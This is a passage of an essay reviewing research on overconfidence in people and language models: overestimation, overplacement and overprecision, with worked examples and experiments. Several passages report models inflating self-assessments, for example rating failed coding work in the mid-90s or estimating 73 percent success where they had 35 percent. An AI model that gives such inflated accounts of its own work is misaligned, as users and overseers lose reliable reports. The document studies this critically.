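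The hard-easy coefficient measures how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy grows as questions get harder. It works much like the weight on the prior expectation in the quiz model. A perfectly calibrated model would have a coefficient of 0, and one that made good guesses but reported the same confidence every time would have a coefficient of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest, at 0.053.

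Some models may have answered from memorized life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check for this, and it found strong evidence in 22 percent of all answers and in more than 70 percent of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only the answers with no such evidence. Memorization also does not fully explain the reasoning models' advantage. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, had a coefficient of only 0.18 even though it showed strong evidence of memorization in just one answer out of 751.

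Reasoning didn't guarantee good calibration on other questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-o3 were both about 81 percent confident on the law school puzzles, but Sonnet got 42 percent right and o3 got 97 percent right.

All of these results are gaps in item confidence, so they mix overestimation with overprecision. They also concern models that newer ones have replaced.

### Newer models grading their own work

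The nearest equivalent to an estimated total score comes from a side experiment in *AgentTime* by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026). They gave models a working program with its documentation and had them write a new version from scratch. Each model then rated its own work from 0 to 100, without seeing the tests that determined its actual score.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points, and they rated themselves highly even when they had failed. In a later round with a slightly different procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, with some ratings in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50.

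Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. But when asked to rebuild the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated themselves around 70 and scored 7 and 14.5, respectively. Opus 5 thus underestimated its good work and greatly overestimated its worst, as the hard-easy effect would predict.

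These figures call for some caution because the researchers asked "How well did you do?" without telling the models that 100 meant passing every hidden test. A model could reasonably have taken off points for untidy code. Opus 5 also averaged 96.8 percent, which left it little room to overestimate.

The errors are larger where success is rarer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports how three models judged their own solutions to 100 difficult programming tasks. After finishing, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73 percent chance of success on average but had succeeded on 35 percent of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 percent and had succeeded on 22 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 percent and had succeeded on 27 percent. A more adversarial review helped somewhat. The models gave at least a 70 percent chance of success to 72 percent of their failed attempts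 with an ordinary review, and to 45 percent with an adversarial one.

Reasoning appears to help less on such work than it did on LifeEval. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that reasoning models predicted their own success on tasks with many steps no better than other models, and sometimes worse. Several leading models overestimated themselves more as they progressed through the task. In the quiz experiment, by contrast, doing the task brought people's estimates much closer to the truth.

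### Does the hard-easy effect survive in newer models?

In most of the recent evidence, models' estimates of their own success rise relative to their accuracy when tasks are harder, although the size of this effect varies a great deal. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares 12 models on standard and hard tasks. All 12 showed the effect when their success estimates came from ratings of the effort a task would take. The GPT model's overestimate grew from 1.5 percentage points on the standard tasks to 25.7 on the hard ones. Claude underestimated its success by 16.9 points on the standard tasks and 6.0 on the hard ones, so it showed the effect without ever overestimating.

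The measured overestimation also depended on the wording of the question. On the standard tasks, the GPT model's estimates were 10.8 points too high when they came from its stated confidence, but only 0.4 points too high when they came from a rating of its ability.

The effect was much weaker in *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), in which three models read descriptions of computer tasks and predicted whether they would succeed. GLM-5.2, the strongest, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The two small models overestimated by more, but their gaps also grew by only 2 or 3 points. One of them, Tmax-9B, succeeded on 55 percent of the easier tasks and 32 percent of the harder ones, so its predictions must have fallen by nearly as much as its performance. The models' predictions reflected the added difficulty but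 were too high for both sets.

Models also differ in how far their confidence on individual factual questions exceeds their accuracy. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 90 percent confident in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5 percent, and its accuracy was 82.9 percent. Claude Fable 5, also with 123 answers, had an average confidence of about 92 percent and an accuracy of about 89 percent. In a second condition, with "buried" evidence, Fable 5's accuracy fell by 9 points and its confidence by only 4.

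*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found an exception to the usual pattern of overconfidence on hard questions. When the answers were unknowable, which should have made the questions hardest of all, strong models tended to be underconfident. They usually reported the lowest confidence available, 25 percent, though their guesses were right far more often than that. Models may default to low confidence when a question is recognizably hopeless, but not when its difficulty is hidden. The study also found that newer models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models it covered, was the worst calibrated of all.

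### When the model picks the questions

Gigerenzer's complaint about unusual questions assumes that a researcher chooses them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) instead asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each one and then worked on them for almost three weeks.

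The researchers removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's probabilities averaged 61.7 percent, which implies about 54 solutions. It found 9, an impressive result in mathematics, but it had overestimated its total by about 45.

The model's probabilities still gave some indication of which conjectures it was more likely to solve. It solved 3 of the 8 that it rated between 80 and 89 percent, and 2 of the 42 that it rated between 50 and 59 percent. But it greatly underestimated how difficult the problems were overall.

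Letting the model choose the conjectures removes the researcher's influence but introduces a different kind of selection. If the model's estimates are noisy, some conjectures will get a high rating by chance and end up on a list of everything rated above 50 percent. Nobody knows how the model would have rated the conjectures it left out, so the experiment can't show how much it overestimates itself in general. The selection still doesn't excuse the ratings, because a well-calibrated forecaster allows for noise before stating a number, and about 60 percent of the conjectures it rated at 60 percent would turn out to be solvable.

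### Optimistic about scores, pessimistic about speed

People overestimate or underestimate how quickly they will finish a task, as well as how they score on tests. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to predict how long they would take to rebuild a program. GPT-5.5 predicted an average of 72 minutes and took 17.5, while Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes and took 85. Both tended to guess about an hour and a half, almost regardless of the task.

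These guesses seem to rest almost entirely on a prior expectation of how long a task will take. Opus 4.8 was fairly accurate on average only because its tasks took about as long as it always guesses. GPT-5.5 had a similar habit but worked faster, so its guesses were far too pessimistic. On the same kind of task, GPT-5.5 greatly overestimated the quality of its work and predicted that it would need four times as long as it did.

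## Overplacement: believing one beats others by more than one does

To measure overplacement, researchers compare the advantage a respondent thinks she has over someone else with the advantage she really has. Moore and Healy use this formula:

overplacement = (expected own score − expected other's score) − (actual own score − actual other's score)

A negative result means that she underplaced herself.

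The second half of the formula subtracts the actual difference in scores, so people who really are better than others don't count as overplacing themselves merely for believing it. Suppose a quiz champion expects to score 9 and expects her opponent to score 5. (The quiz scores in this section are invented unless they come from a named experiment.) If she is right about both, her overplacement is 4 − 4, or zero. If she scores 9 and her opponent scores only 3, she has underplaced herself by 2 points, even though she expected to win.

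Most members of a group can also be right to think they are above average. If nine people score 6 and one scores 0, the average is 5.4, and nine of the ten people beat it. None of them beats the median, which is 6, and no more than half of any group can be above its median.

Rearranging the formula shows that overplacement equals how much someone overestimates her own score minus how much she overestimates the other person's. Someone who overestimates her own score by 2 points and the other person's by 3 has underplaced herself by 1 point.

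### Why hard quizzes make people feel inferior

People tend to rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. Experienced drivers think they are better than average, but beginners, who still find driving hard, think they are worse. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average participant saw only a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, although two opponents can't both be that likely to lose.

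Moore and Healy explain this by extending their model of how people estimate their own scores. A student's gut feeling about her own score is her best evidence about how hard the quiz was for everyone. But the feeling also reflects her own luck or skill and random noise, which are not evidence about other people. She should therefore rely more on her prior expectation when she estimates their scores than when she estimates her own.

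In the earlier example, where students expected a score of 5, the weight on that expectation was 2/8 for a student's own score. For another person's score it is (*P* + *N*) / (*Q* + *P* + *N*), or 4/8, where the variances are again 4 for the quiz (*Q*), 2 for the person (*P*) and 2 for the noise (*N*). On average, this gives the following estimates:

| Actual score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of another's score | Believed advantage |
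|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 | −0.75 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

If the others did just as well as she did, her real advantage is zero, so the last column is her overplacement. She overestimates her score but underplaces herself after the hard quiz, and underestimates her score but overplaces herself after the easy one.

If she expected to score 5 but feels that she scored 9, she attributes 2 of the 4 extra points to an easy quiz, 1 to her own luck or skill, and 1 to error in the feeling. Only the point she attributes to her own luck or skill sets her apart from other people.

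To correct the error, the student needs information about the others, because learning her own exact score wouldn't help. With no noise, the weight on the prior becomes *P* / (*Q* + *P*), or 2/6, so a student who knows she scored 9 estimates that others scored about 7.7. She then believes she is 1.3 points ahead, which is slightly worse than before.

The same logic applies to risks. Smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, yet believe they are at less risk than other smokers. Moore and Healy suggest that people know more about their own habits than about anyone else's, so they overestimate a rare danger for themselves, and even more for others.

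### What the 18 quizzes showed about placement

In the 2008 experiment, students also estimated the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They overplaced themselves by an average of 0.48 points after easy quizzes and underplaced themselves by 1.36 after hard ones. The error on medium quizzes was 0.04. These errors did not clearly change over the 18 rounds.

Before the quizzes, the students on average expected the other person to get the same score as they would, even though Moore and Healy had advertised the study as "Tons o' Trivia", which probably attracted people who like quizzes.

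The students' later estimates also fit the theory. They relied less on their own performance and more on their prior expectation when estimating the other person's score than when estimating their own. In a regression, the two coefficients were 0.31 and 0.28. Estimates of the other person's score also rose with the quiz's average score, even after accounting for the student's own score, so students seem to have considered how hard the questions would be for someone else.

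Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64. Within a single quiz, however, the correlation was positive (0.29), because both measures rise when a student expects a higher score for herself and fall when her actual score is higher.

This difference matters when comparing strong and weak performers. Suppose the average score on a hard quiz is 2 and students reason as in the table above. A student who scored 0 will typically estimate her own score at 1.25 and others' at 2.5. She thinks she is 1.25 points behind but is really 2 behind, so she overplaces herself by 0.75. A classmate who scored 4 estimates his own score at 4.25 and others' at 4.5. He thinks he is 0.25 behind but is really 2 ahead, so he underplaces himself by 2.25. The class underplaces itself on average, even though its weakest members overplace themselves. If people and models take the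 same test and one group does much better, a similar difference in overplacement could appear between them without either group reasoning badly.

### Can most people be better than average?

Much of the popular evidence for overplacement comes from surveys. In a 1981 study by Svenson, 82.5 percent of the American participants put themselves among the top 30 percent of drivers in their group. This doesn't necessarily mean that most of them were deceiving themselves.

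*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2009) explains why people aren't necessarily biased when most of them say they are better than the median, even though only half of them can be.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument also depends on people who say they are above the median being sure of it, and few people know exactly how skilled they are. Someone who sees a 55 percent chance that she is above the median can reasonably say that she is. The argument then holds only if just half of people would reach that view when everyone judged the evidence correctly. This is false when good news is common and bad news is rare.

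Benoît and colleagues illustrate this with equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-skilled drivers, whose chances of having an accident in a given period are 80, 40 and 0 percent. In a group of 15 such drivers who know these figures but not their own skill, four of the five low-skilled drivers and two of the five medium-skilled ones would be expected to have an accident. Of the nine drivers without an accident, five would be highly skilled.

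Each of the nine can therefore conclude that she has a 5/9 chance of being in the top third. So 60 percent of drivers rank themselves above average without making a mistake. The six who had accidents know they are not highly skilled. Averaged over all 15 drivers, the believed chance of being in the top third is one-third, as it should be.

Some claims could not all come from a rational group. Suppose seven out of ten people each believe they have at least an even chance of finishing in the top three. If they were right, an average of at least 3.5 of them would finish there, which is impossible. If only six believed this, they could all be right. In general, if a share *x* of a group believe they have at least a chance *q* of being in the top *y*, where *y* is smaller than *q*, their beliefs can all be rational only if *q* × *x* is no greater than *y*.

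This rule allows nearly everyone in a group to rationally believe they have a slightly better than even chance of being in the top half. A survey that only counts how many people call themselves better than the median therefore can't show overplacement, no matter how many do. Svenson's figure would show it if each driver meant "I have at least an even chance of being in the top 30 percent", because 0.5 × 82.5 percent is about 41 percent, well over 30. But nobody asked the drivers how sure they were.

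People who call themselves "above average" may mean different things by it. Benoît and colleagues describe a man who thinks his IQ has a 45 percent chance of being 80, a 45 percent chance of being 110, and a 10 percent chance of being 115. By his own estimate, he is probably above the median of 100, but his expected IQ is 97, so he could honestly answer either "above average" or "below average."

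### One set of bets, two conclusions

Benoît and colleagues then used bets to measure how sure people were. They recruited participants through a research center at Carnegie Mellon University and analyzed the choices of 129 people who were about to take an easy quiz of math and logic puzzles. Each person chose whether to try for $10 by ranking high enough on the quiz or through a random draw with a known chance of winning.

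Offered a 50 percent draw, 74 percent preferred to bet that they would finish in the top half. As the drivers show, this proves nothing. The other two bets were more demanding:

| | Top 30 percent, or a 50 percent draw | Top half, or a 60 percent draw |
|---|---|---|
| Share who bet on their own rank | 51.9% | 64.3% |
| Most that rational beliefs allow | 60% | 83.3% |
| Share of these bettors who reached that rank | 32.8% | 54.9% |
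| Least that rational beliefs imply | 50% | 60% |

The 2009 paper used only the first two rows. Both shares were below the limit, so Benoît and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that people behaved rationally. They added that they had not ruled out overplacement either.

In a later version of the paper with almost the same title, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) reached the opposite conclusion after checking how many of the bettors had ranked high enough. Only about a third of those who bet on reaching the top 30 percent did, when at least half should have. In a rational group, the chance of a shortfall that large is below 1 percent. The shortfall on the other bet was small enough to be luck.

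They also ran a new experiment, in which 74 undergraduates stated their chance of finishing in the top half. Their answers averaged 67.2 percent. The average should have been 50 percent, or just under 52 because the menu offered only even numbers.

Scores on a five-question practice quiz show where the error came from. The 31 students who got all five questions right gave themselves, on average, a 71 percent chance of making the top half, and 71 percent did. The 36 who got three or four right gave themselves nearly a 70 percent chance, but only about 40 percent made it.

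People did overplace themselves, at least on these easy quizzes, and the earlier logical point still holds. In both experiments, the tests that only counted how many people were confident failed to detect the error. Detecting it required either the participants' real ranks or the average of their stated chances.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Participants may have bet on themselves because they enjoyed it, and in the second experiment, overstating one's chance by 30 percentage points cost less than 54 cents on average. People who didn't realize that the quiz was easy for everyone could also have overplaced themselves without reasoning badly, as in Moore and Healy's model. But half of the participants in the first experiment saw a chart of other people's scores before betting, and it made no difference to their bets, which counts against this second explanation.

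### A random person or the average person?

Many studies ask people to compare themselves with an average student or a typical driver. Moore and Healy asked about one randomly chosen person instead.

This wording gives the question a clear answer. It also suits belief distributions, because a person who knows nothing specific about the chosen participant should report how she thinks everyone's scores are spread out. The average of a large class varies much less than one student's score, so a student could be almost certain that the average is between 5 and 6 while having no idea whether the person in the next seat got 2 or 9. A researcher who compared her narrow distribution for the average with the wide spread of individual scores would wrongly judge her overprecise.

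The drawback is noise. A student with sensible beliefs will seem to underplace herself if the computer happens to pick someone who did terribly. On the medium quizzes, where the average error was close to zero, individual results had a standard deviation of 3.91 points. These chance differences tend to cancel out over many people, but one person's result on one quiz is weak evidence of over- or underplacement.

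Measured overplacement also depends on whether people estimate their own and others' scores separately or compare themselves with others directly. Moore and Healy note that direct comparisons generally produce more overplacement on easy tasks and more underplacement on hard ones. Their theory can't explain this, although some research suggests that differences in question wording cause it. Moore's October abstract mentions estimates of one's own and others' performance, which seems to describe the separate method.

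### Who are a model's "others"?

A language model's measured overplacement can depend on whom it is compared with. Suppose a model expects to score 9 and others to score 6, and it does score 9. Its overplacement is zero if the others are people who average 6, 2 points if they are other models that average 8, and 3 points if they are other runs of the same model, which also average 9.

Comparing a model with people is the obvious choice for a study of both, but a model can infer less about people's scores from its own experience of the test, because a question can be easy for a model and hard for a person, or the other way round. The researchers would also need those people's real scores, since a model that claims to beat them may be right.

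How well a model can compare itself with other models depends largely on which ones are in the question. A model may have little information about those released after its training, so its estimate of how good they are would be a guess.

Further runs of the same model seem the closest match for a person estimating another participant's score, because in both cases the group's real advantage over the others is zero on average. But runs of one model differ from one another much less than people do, so in Moore and Healy's theory *P*, the variance due to the person, is close to zero for them. A model that reasoned well and knew that the others were copies would therefore estimate the same score for them as for itself. It would show no overplacement even on an easy test, where a person who reasoned equally well would show some.

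### Models and the "randomly chosen person"

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to repeat Moore and Healy's placement test with models. They gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high school to expert level. Each model estimated how many it could answer correctly, then how many a "randomly chosen person", a layman and an expert could. It answered the questions themselves in separate prompts.

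GPT-4o and Llama 3 estimated that a random person would do worse than they would, while Claude 3's estimates for itself and a random person differed little. All three gave lower estimates for laymen and higher ones for experts.

Xu and colleagues call the low estimates for the random person underplacement. They subtract the self-estimate from the estimate for the other person, which reverses Moore and Healy's formula. By Moore and Healy's definition, GPT-4o and Llama 3 overplaced themselves.

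A more serious problem with the "actual" scores of the others is that no other people took the test. Xu and colleagues told each model to answer as a random person, a layman or an expert, and used its score in that role. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so the random person got about the same score as the model. A real person with no training in physics would get about 25 percent on four-option expert questions by guessing. If GPT-4o predicted a lower score for such a person than for itself, it was probably right, but this method counts the difference as an error.

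The experiment shows that a label like "expert" changes a model's estimates much more than it changes its answers, but it can't show whether these models overplace themselves relative to people.

### Trusting an answer because it is one's own

A model might also rate itself too highly because it trusts its own answers more than the same answers from someone else. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models. They showed each model a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They presented the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's.

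The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average gap was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers used the probability the model gave to the word "true", 18.1 when they asked for a percentage, and 26.8 when the model chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The gap varied a lot between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, had gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

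Flattery would have produced the opposite result, with the model more confident in the user's answers than in its own. A difference in answer quality cannot explain the gap either. The researchers presented all four options in turn, so the model's "own" answer was often one it would not have chosen.

This resembles overplacement on a single question, since the model judges the two answers differently when there is no real difference between them. But judging a visible answer is a different task from estimating how many questions an unseen stranger got right, and a user is not a rival test-taker. For a study like Moore's, the finding matters mainly as a warning about procedure, because a model may estimate a higher score in the same conversation as its answers than when those answers are presented as somebody else's.

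### Do models think people are smarter than they are?

A model that overestimates people will tend to underplace itself. HSE University reports in *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* that models often play "too smart" in a guessing game and lose because they overestimate how logical people are.

In this game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If the others have also worked this out, the best choice is 22, and so on down to zero. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a type of analysis in which each player assumes that everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead than she does. This is a kind of overplacement, since the assumption can't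 be true for every player.

The original paper is by Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), *Strategizing with AI*. They had five models play against descriptions of the people in earlier experiments, 50 times per game, and found that the models usually chose lower numbers than those people had. But the best choice is also lower than the average, so a low number doesn't prove that a model expected too much of its opponents. The fairer comparison is with the number that would have won, which is the set fraction of the people's average:

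| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics freshmen, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

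The models' averages were too low in 11 of these 20 cases and too high in 9. Llama 4 Maverick consistently expected too much of people, and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did. The two GPT models more often expected too little. HSE University's headline is therefore too strong for models in general. (The table leaves out games with two players, where zero is the best choice whatever the opponent does.)

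These beliefs are also inferences from the numbers, because Alekseenko and colleagues didn't ask the models what average they expected. And they told every model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, which makes the game a poor test of whether a model thinks it is better than people.

*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that model-based players reasoned only zero to one step ahead, fewer than people do in similar experiments. Model size may be part of the reason. When Alekseenko and colleagues tried Llama models of several sizes in the second game in the table, the smallest chose 53 on average and the largest 17.7.

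People treat models as more sophisticated opponents than other people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), the same participants played the guessing game against other people and against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and chose lower numbers against the models. If Moore asked people to estimate the scores of "others", their answers could depend on whether they pictured a person or a chatbot.

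## Overprecision: being too sure of one's belief

A student can correctly estimate her own score and everyone else's and still be much too sure of both estimates. Moore and Healy define overprecision as a belief distribution that is narrower than reality warrants. A distribution that is too wide is underprecise.

The mean absolute deviation (MAD) measures this width. Suppose a student gives a 10 percent chance to a score of 6, 80 percent to 7 and 10 percent to 8. (The quiz scores in this section are invented unless they come from a named study.) Her mean is 7. The MAD is the average distance from the mean, with each score weighted by its probability, so hers is 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2.

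Suppose that students in her position really score 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, each equally often. The distances from the mean of 7 are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the true MAD is 6/5, or 1.2. She is overprecise by the rule in Moore's April listing, because 0.2 is less than 1.2. She doesn't overestimate her score, since 7 is right on average.

### Three hard cases

A narrow belief can be reasonable. A student who has checked her ten answers against the textbook might put 100 percent on a score of 7, so her belief has a MAD of zero. If students who check their answers always get the score they expect, the true MAD is also zero, and she is as certain as she should be. She would look overprecise only if a researcher compared her belief with the spread of scores across the whole class, which doesn't reflect what she knows.

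The April rule works less well when a belief is narrow but centered on the wrong score. Suppose a student gives 10, 80 and 10 percent to scores of 6, 7 and 8, but students in her position get 2, 3 and 4 with those same probabilities. Both distributions have a MAD of 0.2, so by the April rule she isn't overprecise, even though she gave no chance to the score she got. The MAD measures distances from a distribution's own mean, so shifting the whole distribution by four points doesn't change it.

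This may be what Moore wants. Her estimate is 4 points too high, which already counts as overestimation, and counting it again as overprecision would mix two measures he is trying to separate. But in the everyday sense she is far too sure of herself. The average squared distance between her estimate and the actual scores is 16.2. The rule leaves out 16 of that, which comes from estimating 4 points too high, and includes only the 0.2 that comes from the spread of the scores. Her own distribution implies an average squared distance of 0.2. She is therefore extremely overprecise if 0.2 is compared with 16.2, but not if only the spreads are compared.

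The MAD works well for someone who is certain of an underestimate. If a student is sure that she scored 4, but students in her position are equally likely to score 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, her belief has a MAD of 0, while the true MAD is 1.2.

### Where does the true distribution come from?

These examples all assume that we know how "students in her position" score. But a single score has no spread, so if a researcher treated it as the true distribution, the MAD would be zero and anyone who expressed any doubt would be underprecise.

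One solution is to pool many people's misses, meaning the gap between each person's estimate and actual score. Pooling their raw scores wouldn't work, because scores can vary even when everyone is certain. For example, ten students who know for certain that they scored 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 all miss by zero, which fits their certainty, but their scores have a MAD of 2.5. Pooling misses can show that a group is overprecise, but not which of its members are.

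Another solution is to repeat the test. People remember the questions, but a language model can take the same test a hundred times with no memory of earlier runs. The spread of its scores is a poor guide to how uncertain it should be, though. Suppose a model gives identical answers on every run and always scores 6, so its true MAD is zero. If it can't tell whether it scored 3 or 9, it should report a wide distribution, but the rule would then count it as underprecise.

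The problem disappears if the question is about other people's scores, because those vary from person to person. Li, Hale and Moore (2025) used this approach in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* In their first study, 381 people predicted baseball results, solved visual puzzles and guessed strangers' weights from photographs. After each task they estimated what percentage of participants had got each score from 0 to 10.

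On average, participants were underprecise on all three tasks. Their beliefs about the baseball scores had an average variance of 5.6, compared with 2.4 for the actual scores. People who know little about the other participants may sensibly spread their estimates widely, and giving them a slider for every possible score may encourage them to use every slider. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of overprecision is unconventional. It produced the opposite of the usual finding, so the choice of benchmark can matter a great deal.

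Neither of Moore's listings settles which of these benchmarks he used.

### Ranges and single answers

Most earlier researchers avoided the need for a true distribution by asking for 90 percent intervals. A participant answers a question such as "How long is the Nile River?" with a range that she is 90 percent sure contains the answer. Over many questions, 90 percent of her ranges should contain the correct answer. According to Moore and Healy, fewer than half usually do.

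This test detects the error of the student who was sure she had scored about 7 but got 3, because her range doesn't include her actual score. But it can't distinguish her from someone whose estimates are right on average but whose ranges are too narrow. It also requires many answers, since a single range either contains the true value or doesn't.

A range also contains less information than a distribution. Two students may both be certain they scored between 6 and 8, but if one puts 80 percent on 7 and the other considers all three scores equally likely, their MADs are 0.2 and 0.67. But the MAD loses information too. Suppose Ann puts 96 percent on a score of 5 and 2 percent each on 0 and 10, while Ben puts 80 percent on 5 and 10 percent each on 4 and 6. Both have a MAD of 0.2, even though Ann is surer of her exact score and Ben is surer that he didn't get zero.

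Item confidence can't separate overprecision from overestimation, because a single probability determines both the expected score and the width of the belief. Someone who gives herself a probability *p* of earning one point on a question has an expected score of *p* and a MAD of 2*p*(1 − *p*). If her confidence rises from 70 to 90 percent, her MAD falls from 0.42 to 0.18, but her expected score also rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

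### How precise were the quiz-takers?

In Moore and Healy's 2008 experiment, students gave a probability for each possible score, so the researchers could work out 90 percent ranges without asking for them. For each estimate, they found the range of scores whose total probability came closest to 90 percent. On average, this range covered 3.11 of the 11 possible scores, and students gave it a 90.5 percent chance of containing the actual score, but it did so only 73.1 percent of the time.

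Overestimation and overplacement changed direction with quiz difficulty, but overprecision didn't. Students were too sure on easy, medium and hard quizzes, in every round, and about both their own scores and other people's. Moore and Healy found the same thing when they used ranges from 50 to 80 percent, compared variances, or looked only at the score each student thought most likely.

Most of the overprecision arose before the quiz, when the students' ranges contained the actual score only 55.1 percent of the time. After they took the quiz, the figure rose to 85.6 percent. Beforehand, the students didn't know whether the quiz would be easy, medium or hard, so a sensible distribution would have put a lot of probability near both ends of the scale. A narrow range in the middle would miss most scores on the easy and hard quizzes.

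The students had some sense of when they might be wrong. After the quiz, wider ranges tended to go with larger errors in their estimates of their own scores, with a correlation of 0.54. For other people's scores, the correlation was 0.23. Students with narrower ranges also underestimated themselves less on easy quizzes and overestimated themselves less on hard ones. Someone who knows more should be both more certain and more accurate, so certainty is not in itself an error.

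Moore and Healy's theory explains that relationship but not the overprecision, as they acknowledge. In the earlier example, a student's beliefs about her score had a variance of 6 before the quiz (4 for the quiz and 2 for the person), and her gut feeling had a noise variance of 2. By Bayes's rule, the variance of her belief after the quiz should be (6 × 2) / (6 + 2), or 1.5. If she thought the noise variance was only 0.5, she would report a variance of about 0.46 and be overprecise. The theory doesn't explain this mistake because it assumes that people know how unreliable their gut feelings are.

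### Do different measures of certainty agree?

If people have a single degree of certainty about a belief, it shouldn't matter much how a researcher asks for it. Moore and Hale invited forecasts on this question in 2021, and Moore, Li and Hale invited more in *Correlating Different Measures of Overprecision* (2023).

The experiment behind the later forecasts used ten blurred images. About 240 people decided which of two things each image showed, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player, and estimated how many they had got right. They then expressed their certainty about that estimate in four ways:

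- They bet up to a dollar that it was within one point of their actual score.
- They rated their confidence that it was within one point, from 1 to 7.
- They gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained their score.
- They filled in a distribution, from which the researchers took the probability of the most likely score and its two neighbors.

In a poster on this work, Li, Hale and Moore (2023) reported the correlations between the four measures:

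| | Bet | Rating | Peak of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.29 | | |
| Peak of distribution | 0.08 | 0.20 | |
| Narrowness of 90% range | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

People who gave narrow ranges were hardly more likely than others to bet on their estimates. The 27 experts had predicted correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. The researchers also simulated respondents who each had one coherent belief and answered with about as much random noise as real people. The simulated respondents' measures had an average correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.13 in the table, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement between measures.

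Li and colleagues conclude that few people have anything as definite as a belief distribution in mind, and that people instead form a rough answer to each question as it comes. When basketball fans predicted the margin of a game, the average correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.20.

Ranges seem to give different results from other measures of confidence in other studies too. People who were more confident should be more surprised to learn that they were wrong. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz found this pattern with some measures of confidence but not with ranges. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, older people are more certain than younger people when they state probabilities, but not when they give ranges.

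Li and colleagues found that overprecision was fairly consistent from task to task when they used the same measure each time. The average correlation between tasks was 0.68, compared with 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement. But they calculated overprecision by subtracting each person's variance from the actual variance on the task, which was the same for everyone. The 0.68 correlation therefore shows only that people who spread their probabilities widely on one task tended to do so on the others, which could be a habit in how they use sliders.

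Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reach a different conclusion about people in general. They accept that the correlations between measures are usually modest but report substantial evidence of a stable "core overconfidence". Both findings could be true, because combining many weakly correlated measures can produce a reliable score. By a standard formula, 20 measures with an average correlation of 0.13 give a combined score with a reliability of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect. A study with only one measure of certainty can't improve its reliability this way.

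### Filling in a distribution can make people surer

In 2010, Moore and two co-authors found that people seemed less overprecise when they filled in a probability distribution than when they gave a range directly. The 90 percent ranges implied by the distributions were wider and contained the truth more often. Moore thought this was because a list of every possible outcome makes people consider that their best guess might be wrong.

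Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023), suspected that asking people to fill in a distribution might itself widen their ranges. People given a slider for each outcome may feel they should assign some probability to every outcome, even those they think are impossible. To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons asked everyone for a best guess, randomly chose some people to fill in a distribution, and then measured everyone's confidence in the same way.

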